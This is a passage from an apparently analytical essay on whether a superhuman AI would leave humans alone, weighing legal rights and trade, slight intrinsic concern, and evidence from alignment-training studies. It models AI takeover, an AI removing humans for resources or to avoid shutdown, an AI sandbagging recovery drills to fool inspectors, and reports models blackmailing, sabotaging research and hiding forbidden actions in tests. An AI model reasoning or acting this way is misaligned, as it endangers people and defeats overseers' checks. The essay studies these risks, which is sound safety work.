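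A right not to be deleted might not be enough to keep an AI from attacking humans. Humans could still make the AI work for them, and Salib and Goldstein suppose that it would then get a payoff of 1,500 and they would get 3,500. The AI would obey, since fighting would bring it only 1,000. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999 to divide, and no division would work. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving it alone. Humans would also lose by keeping their promise, so the AI would have reason to doubt it.

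Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then trade a vaccine for computing power and sue if the buyer didn't provide it. Courts can enforce small trades like this, but not a promise by the two sides not to destroy each other, because the winner could destroy the courts too. The trades give both sides a reason not to attack, since an attack would end all future ones. If each trade earns each side 3, then after 1,667 trades each will have earned more than 5,000, which is more than a successful attack would bring.

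| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

This calculation ignores discounting. With discounting, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next. That exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein think discounting would generally just mean that more trades were necessary, but at δ = 0.99 all future trades together are worth 300, so no number of them would be enough. The problem is less serious if trades are frequent. With a thousand trades a year, the AI needs a yearly discount factor of only about 0.55.

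Even when trade is worth more, each side does better to attack if it expects the other to attack. If each must choose once and for all and peaceful trade is worth 6,000, the AI should trade only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that humans will. If trade is worth 14,000, a 10% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant the rights early, while humans could still control the AI and take everything it produced. Giving up that income would be a believable sign that humans meant to trade, because it would be costly.

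Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace between humans. Salib and Goldstein cite a review of research on war that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But these results concern parties with similar abilities, so they are weak evidence about how an AI that could do without human partners would behave.

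Human work would also have to stay useful to the AI. Comparative advantage ensures this in Thompson's model, but Salib and Goldstein point out that whether it holds depends on what the AI is short of. An AI short of computer chips could gain by paying people to maintain its machines, because people don't need advanced chips to live. But an AI short of energy would do better to take the energy people use than to pay them for work.

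Rights could also make an AI rich enough to win a war. Salib and Goldstein would therefore bar AI systems from investing in weapons or political influence, and from improving themselves without human oversight. The systems would have to tell regulators how they used their computing power, and wouldn't get broad rights to privacy or to copy themselves. Salib and Goldstein still expect rights to reduce the danger overall, because in their model war is almost certain without rights. If a particular AI would have kept the peace anyway, giving it rights could increase the overall danger.

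### Shared law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about what an AI would value. His *Seek Peace, Not Values* argues that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act differently. He thinks an AI would need to be similar enough to humans to use these methods, but wouldn't need to want the same things.

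Hanson compares living with AI to choosing a country to move to. Most people would care whether they could earn a living there and be safe from thieves, and few would consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. Once AI far surpassed humans, a better comparison would be choosing a country to retire to. Retirees earn little from work, so they mainly need the country to respect their property. In a very rich AI economy, even a modest amount of property might pay for a comfortable life.

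Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on human work remaining valuable, but Hanson's retirees would be safe even if b were zero. K would protect them, because an AI that robbed them would break rules it also relied on. However, this protects only people who own property. If AI companies bought up farmland and raised the price of food, people without property could starve without anyone breaking the law.

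*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies to Hanson that trading with the world's economy would be far worse for you than if that economy wanted to please you. This is true, but it doesn't show that anyone can build an AI that wants to please people. Law could still be useful if attempts to give AI the right values only partly worked. Values would matter too, because an AI that cared about people might obey the law even when it could get away with breaking it.

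### When the law leaves humans out

AI systems could respect one another's property without respecting human property. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* (If Anyone Builds It) points out that human societies give animals legal protection only where human values call for it. For example, farmers have to respect one another's ownership of fields, but this gives the mice that live there no rights.

Hanson's argument partly answers this objection. As with the general rules that spread in Europe, taking property from one group may alarm everyone else who relies on the same rules. A weaker AI might defend human property because it feared losing its own next. But other owners will not be alarmed if they can clearly distinguish themselves from the victims. Georgia's planters took Cherokee land without worrying about their own titles, and AI systems might find it just as easy to distinguish themselves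 from humans. Shared ownership could make that distinction harder. If humans and AI systems held shares in the same companies, an AI that seized the human shares would disrupt businesses that other AIs depended on.

Strong parties have also seized property even when doing so harmed the economy. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which took everything its victims owned and used the money to find more victims. It targeted rich merchants in particular. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with the Portuguese, since they couldn't recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. The king and nobles could do little to stop the Inquisition. Because it gained money while the country lost trade, the benefits of trade gave merchants little protection from it.

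A shift in power can also undermine property without a war. Salib and Goldstein describe humans and an AI that are equally strong, where a war between them would destroy 20% of everything they own. Each side expects a war to leave it with 40% on average, so both prefer a deal that gives them more. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90%, it expects 72% from a war, and any peaceful deal must leave humans with less than 28%. If the AI is sure to win and a war would destroy nothing, it has no reason to leave humans anything.

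Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to an AI that strong: "We are dead either way." But they think it would have to be very powerful, since even a small risk of defeat or a loss of valuable equipment would make war costly. Humans could raise that cost by building a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Losing those chips would hurt the AI much more than it would hurt people. But like nuclear missiles, such a system would raise c as well as K.

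### How dependence and rights conflict

Rights that make an AI richer can also make it less dependent on humans. An AI that owns computing power can keep spare copies of itself, and this kind of self-repair weakens the incentive to help in Lo and Zhao's model. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AI systems inalienable rights to own their weights and the computing power they need to exist. Humans could then no longer choose which systems to restore.

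A narrower set of rights might avoid much of this problem. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that people can take an AI offline temporarily without permanently harming it, so legal status needn't prevent safety checks. A government could let an AI earn money and rent computing power while humans kept control of backups, chip factories and restarts. The AI's earnings would then work like Lo and Zhao's rewards in ordinary times, which can sustain help even when self-repair improves.

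### Putting the conditions in place

Governments and developers would need to check regularly that the AI still depended on people and gained from trading with them. The table lists some possible ways to create each condition and some signs that it is failing.

| Condition | How to create it | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| AI needs human repairs | Developers keep backups, spare chips and restart controls in human hands | Systems recover faster each year in drills without human help |
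| Humans reward the right systems | Regulators test inspectors on systems whose behaviour they already know | Inspectors make more mistakes, or systems behave worse where nobody inspects them |
| Repairs keep pace with AI numbers | Governments license new copies only as repair capacity grows | Repair capacity per copy falls |
| Checking doesn't depend on volunteers | Governments fund inspections with a charge on AI use | Firms that avoid inspections gain customers |
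| Trade pays better than war | Courts enforce contracts with AI, and buyers pay in instalments | AI systems earn less and less of their income from humans |
| The same property law covers humans and AI | Both use the same courts and registers and own shares in the same companies | AI systems settle disputes privately, or new laws make exceptions for human property |

The right thresholds would depend on the system. The 85.5% accuracy minimum applies only to the worked example, and nobody has measured how often real AI lineages fail together or how much they lose by helping.

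An AI that understood the drills could deliberately recover slowly, so inspectors should also check things that are harder to fake, such as who runs the power stations and chip factories. If machines could run the whole supply chain without human help, the AI would no longer depend on people, however slowly it recovered in a drill.

A warning is useful only if humans can still act on it. Salib and Goldstein expect that people would unite to withdraw AI rights after a failed attack. A peaceful AI that gradually bought the power stations might never provoke such a response. Governments could set limits in advance, for example by automatically halting AI purchases of power stations once human operators could no longer restart the grid by themselves.

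## Building in concern for humans that does not depend on their usefulness

Repairs, trade and shared property law protect people only while an AI needs them or has something to fear. An AI that no longer needed people or had anything to fear would leave them alone only if it cared about them for their own sake. In the removal rule, its intrinsic concern, v, would have to outweigh the keeping cost by itself. Non-monetary benefits predicted people's tolerance of wild animals better than money did, which is some precedent for this. Christiano and Soares have argued at length about whether an AI would have such concern and whether a small amount would help people.

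### Whether an AI would care a little

Christiano starts from how humans treat creatures that have no power over them. People care, at least slightly, about cows getting what the cows want. They kill cows for food but wouldn't kill them for an arbitrarily small gain. Christiano thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on satisfying the wishes of whatever weak creatures exist.

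A trillionth would be far less. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano puts it at $100 a year for all of humanity and notes that most societies would pay much more than that for all sorts of goals. Soares wrote the piece about an AI that was truly indifferent to people, but Christiano objects that total indifference is what's in dispute. If sparing people takes almost no resources, even a slight preference for or against their survival will matter more than those resources.

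His case for expecting a slight preference is partly statistical. Humans are the only smart minds anyone has seen, and they have some of this concern. A mind with many unrelated preferences also has many chances to include a kind one. Suppose an AI has 100 preferences, each with a 2% chance of including concern for weaker agents. If the chances are independent, the AI has an 87% chance of caring at least a little. If either all 100 preferences include that concern or none do, the chance is still only 2%.

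Christiano adds that training would hardly remove a preference this small, and might even create one, because AI systems learn by imitating people and developers reward them for treating people well.

Every species might wrongly assume that other minds share its quirks. For example, a person might expect AI to like art because humans do. Christiano replies that anyone who builds a powerful AI will wonder whether it will be kind to them, so asking about kindness doesn't stem from a human quirk.

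Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a long list of accidents. For example, people had to trade favours, and they used empathy to predict one another. Christiano thinks a long list makes kindness look less like a fluke, because another mind could lack several of these causes and have others. He thinks such arguments might lower the chance of a kind AI to 50% or somewhat less, but not to nearly zero.

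He finds one opposing argument persuasive. Evolution shaped human feelings before people were clever enough to work out when kindness would benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If they train it for long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap, it will stop being kind. One reader similarly argued that AI systems that spend even a little on humans may be outcompeted by those that don't, unless the systems can agree to stop competing or one of them gets far ahead early.

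### Whether a little concern would be enough

Soares accepts that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on people's preferences in exactly the right way, living humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he thinks most kinds of concern would go wrong. For instance, an AI might grant everyone's wishes, and only the most careful people would survive the results. It would also have to decide what a baby wants, including whether the baby wants to grow up.

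Soares doubts that even humans have the right kind of concern for weaker creatures. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but he would rather spend it on helping fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. An AI might similarly prefer to turn humans into something else.

Concern for something similar to humans can put actual humans in danger, because the temptation to replace them would raise the keeping cost, c, in the removal rule. Suppose an AI values leaving people as they are at 5 per period and could otherwise earn 1 from the space they occupy. It will leave them there. But if it could fill the space with altered humans that it valued at 8, c would rise from 1 to 8, and the AI would do better to replace them.

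Christiano replies that most people don't help others this way. If the creatures they are trying to help hate the help, most people try something else. He adds that people can tell an AI they don't want to die, and it wouldn't need a theory of their ideal wishes to act on that. Soares answers that people might agree to each of a series of small changes and end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start.

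A reader suggested that an AI unsure what people wanted could leave them alone. This is a good reply to part of Soares's worry, because tolerating people requires much less than helping them. An AI can leave people their land, sunlight and freedom without deciding what would be best for them. But it would have to value their being left alone, which an AI that wanted to improve them would not do.

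By the end of the exchange, Soares was somewhat more inclined to think that an AI would keep humans and change them to suit itself instead of killing them. That would not be tolerance either, since people would no longer be living their own lives.

Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, but he doesn't think indifference accounts for most of that risk. Many people could die in fighting during the takeover. AI systems that cared slightly about humans might fail to coordinate to save them, or saving them might take more resources than expected. An AI might also have other preferences about people, such as spite, that outweigh its kindness, although Christiano sees little in training that would reward spite.

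Other preferences can easily outweigh a small kindness. Humans, for example, spend money on protecting animals, but far more on raising them to be eaten. A reader also asked why an AI with a trillionth of its preferences devoted to kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth devoted to enjoying power over others. Protection depends on the total, so a v made up of 1 for kindness and −3 for something else protects nobody.

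### What a trillionth would buy

A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts, roughly 20 times humanity's present power use. That would easily run shelters for everyone. But Earth catches about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, by Yudkowsky's figure, which is 450 times more than a trillionth. An AI that had only the Sun's energy and gave people a trillionth of it would not be giving enough to keep Earth sunlit.

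If the AI owned N stars as bright as the Sun, the sunlight that falls on Earth would be 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰/N of its income. A trillionth of its income would be enough to cover that sunlight once N reached about 450. The table compares what the AI would set aside with the sunlight that falls on Earth.

| Stars the AI owns | A trillionth of its income | A millionth of its income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/450 of Earth's light | 2,200 times Earth's light |
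| 450 | equal to Earth's light | 1 million times Earth's light |
| 100 billion | 220 million times Earth's light | 220 trillion times Earth's light |

If the AI had a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, a trillionth of their output would be far more than enough. Even if it had to leave an empty band in its swarm to keep Earth's whole path clear, a trillionth would be enough once it had about 43 million stars.

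However, the agent would have to decide whether to leave Earth its sunlight long before it controlled the light of 450 Suns. To control that much, it would have to spread a few dozen light years, which would take centuries at a tenth of the speed of light. If it gave people only a trillionth of the light it controlled at the time, Earth would freeze before that share was large enough to keep it warm.

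An AI that budgeted for its whole future could be generous earlier, provided that it was patient. Suppose it will have only the Sun for 1,000 years and a million Suns from then on. With a yearly discount factor of δ, that future is worth as much to it as a steady income of

1 + 999,999 × δ¹⁰⁰⁰

With a discount factor of δ = 0.999, the AI's future is worth about 368,000 Suns to it, and a trillionth of that is 800 times the sunlight Earth receives. With δ = 0.99, the same future is worth only 44 Suns, and a trillionth of that is about a tenth of the sunlight Earth receives. If two AIs have the same future and the same degree of kindness but differ in patience in this way, only the more patient one would set aside enough to spare Earth.

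Delay deprives the AI of a share of everything it would ever own, so the loss grows with the number of stars it could reach. If that share is a billionth, the top of Christiano's range, an AI that gives humans a trillionth of its concern would care a thousand times too little to accept the delay.

### Concern for what existing people want

One way to build in concern is to make an AI value the wishes of the people alive now. This would rule out Soares's altered humans, who might be happier but are not the people the AI was supposed to care about.

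An AI built to give people what they want could do so more easily by changing their wishes. If it persuaded them to prefer living in a small reserve, it could move them there with their consent. Developers could train it to follow the wishes people had before it began to influence them, but those wishes would go out of date. People also disagree, and a concern limited to existing people would not protect their future children. A simpler version would give every person, including those born later, a veto over being moved or altered. An AI could respect a veto without understanding much about human happiness, though it would still have to work out who can decide for a baby.

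### Goals that level off

An AI might also leave people alone because it has little use for more resources. Let R be what it owns, measured in Suns. Compare an AI with a linear goal, which values R at 50R, with one whose goal levels off, which values it at

100R/(R + 1).

One Sun is worth 50 under both goals, but total value under the second can never exceed 100. Suppose leaving people alone means the AI loses 1% of R, as a delay might if the AI is fairly impatient.

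| Suns owned | Loss with the linear goal | Loss with the goal that levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.0001 |

Suppose each AI's concern for people is worth a fixed 0.1, and removing them would use no resources. The AI with the linear goal would remove them in every row. The other would remove them if it owned one Sun but leave them alone if it owned 100. It could therefore kill people early on for resources that would matter little to it later.

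This may be why the AI systems that Christiano thinks might kill people include ones that don't value ten times the resources ten times as much. Such an AI gets most of what it wants from its first few stars, so the prospect of owning a galaxy does little to reduce the importance of what it loses early on by sparing humans.

An AI whose goal levels off also still has a motive to protect itself. At 10,000 Suns, it has almost 100 units of value to lose. If people had a 1 in 500 chance of shutting it down for good, removing them would be worth about 0.2 units. That is twice the value of its concern for them and 2,000 times the value of the resources.

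Finally, every part of the AI's goal has to level off. If 1% of its motivation came from the linear goal, it would lose 50 by leaving people alone at 10,000 Suns. Developers would have trouble ruling this out in an AI with as many preferences as Christiano expects, because having so many makes it likely that the AI wants more of something without limit, just as it makes some kindness likely.

### Aversion to irreversible acts

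An AI that avoided irreversible acts would hesitate to wipe out humanity, since it couldn't undo that and could still do it later. Waiting can make sense even for an AI that doesn't care about people yet. If removing them would save it 3 units of value in total, but it sees a 1% chance that it will one day value them at 1,000 units, keeping them is worth 10 units on average, which is more than the 3 it would save.

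But waiting also causes irreversible losses, since sunlight that nobody collects today is gone for good, and so are galaxies that move out of reach during a delay. Developers would have to teach the AI to treat losing people differently from losing starlight, which is already a kind of concern for people. An AI might also consider death reversible if it had stored a scan of the person's brain. It could even confine everyone to a reserve for centuries without doing anything permanent, because it could let them out at any time.

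### Commitments that hold when costs rise

If a powerful agent's concern for humans has a fixed size, a high enough cost of keeping them will outweigh it, but a rule against removing them would protect them however high the cost.

The rule doesn't require the AI to feel anything like human kindness. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Carlsmith (2025) argues that AI systems with alien motives could still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. For tolerance, those inputs include any situation in which the AI could gain by getting rid of people, and it may never have encountered such a situation in training.

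A rule also has to cover the right acts. One that forbids only killing would let the AI build on farmland and leave people to starve, while one that forbids causing any death would stop it from running a railway. Applying a rule between these two would take judgement, and an AI with a lot to gain could judge in its own favour. Current models can waver under much less pressure, as GPT-5 did when it reversed its decisions to sacrifice itself.

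An AI that kept the rule during a war could also lose to a rival that didn't, and people would then depend on the winner. It would help if the AI systems agreed on the rule before any conflict and could check that the others were keeping it.

These options make up for some of one another's weaknesses. For instance, a veto defines what a rule against removal must protect, and a goal that levels off gives the AI less reason to bend that rule. All of them fail if training doesn't instil them, or instils them only in situations like those the developers anticipated.

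### Whether trained values carry over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this. To follow up Anthropic's blackmail simulations, the researchers retrained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and tested how often, in fictional dilemmas, it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime. They measured the training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

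| Extra training | Text used | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

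Training on the advice examples worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like those in the test, even though the AI in the advice examples faced no temptation itself. The model trained on advice also did better than the others in a broader audit. Training on situations like the test made the model look safer but did not improve its scores on separate audits.

The reasons in the training text seem to have mattered a lot. Before training, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

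In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters behaving well, none of which was written to target blackmail. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards. But those tasks were meant to make the model harmless, so this doesn't test Christiano's worry about training that penalises kindness.

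The improved behaviour may be tied partly to a character called Claude. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had another name. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they believe themselves. An AI that stopped thinking of itself as Claude might therefore lose some of Claude's concern for people.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging. Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what goes on inside models, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The update summarizes the team's experience rather than reporting quantitative experiments, but it covers newer models and real incidents, including attempts to cover up forbidden actions. After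 Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as one of the causes.

The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most direct training generalised badly, and they don't claim that their better methods work everywhere. Lindsey adds that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to check whether a model behaves well for the reasons it was taught.

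*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) uses an economic model to suggest why training sometimes carries over to other situations and sometimes doesn't. In the model, a trainer prescribes an agent's actions in some situations. The agent then adopts preferences that are a compromise between its old ones and ones that fit its training, and follows these new preferences everywhere else.

Developers may do best to train an AI to be somewhat more generous than they want it to be. Suppose, to simplify, that an AI wants to take 10 units more from people than it should, and developers can train it in only half of all situations. In the other half, it gives equal weight to its old and new preferences. If they train it to take exactly the right amount, it will still take 5 units too much in the untrained half, for an average squared error of 12.5. If they train it to take 2 units less than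 the right amount, it will take 4 units too much in the untrained half, and the average squared error falls to 10.

That works only if the AI can't easily keep separate preferences for separate situations. If it can adopt any pattern of preferences, it can learn to be generous in training and stay greedy everywhere else, and Gao and Wolitzky show that the value of generalisation then disappears. A large model may be flexible enough to do this, which would fit the narrow changes Lindsey describes.

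What a model learns from examples of good behaviour also depends on what it learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about how they should behave, followed by identical training. The models learned different values. Developers therefore can't tell from an AI's kindness to people alone whether it cares about their wishes, wants approval or is following a rule that covers only the cases the developers tried.

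Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Lindsey tests tolerance, which means bearing a cost for as long as the people who impose it are there. A model that refuses to blackmail someone passes up only one wrongful act. None of the dilemmas gives the model lasting power over people who can offer it nothing, and none raises the cost of restraint to find the point at which the model abandons it. A model could score perfectly because it has learned that blackmail is wrong, even if its v is zero.

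These results also don't show what happens to trained values in much more capable systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is encouraging, but a superintelligence would differ from today's models in more than size, and Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Researchers could test this by training a model to respect people's wishes, then rewarding it on tasks where ignoring those wishes raises its score, and measuring its concern for people at intervals.

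Bad values may spread more readily than good ones. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, says in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, and that stronger models are more vulnerable. A developer could therefore damage an AI's concern for people while training it to do something else.

Concern for humans also has to pass from each generation of AI to the next. Developers often train new models on answers written by older ones, and *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that this can pass on unwanted traits even after developers filter out the bad examples. Removing some sets of questions didn't stop a new model from resorting to blackmail in a contrived test, but having a different model answer them did. Engels and Nanda expect that once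 a teacher model has good behaviour, that will be easier to pass on too. But an AI that chose the teachers for its own successors would have to want those successors to care about people, and it might leave out that concern if it made them slower or more expensive.
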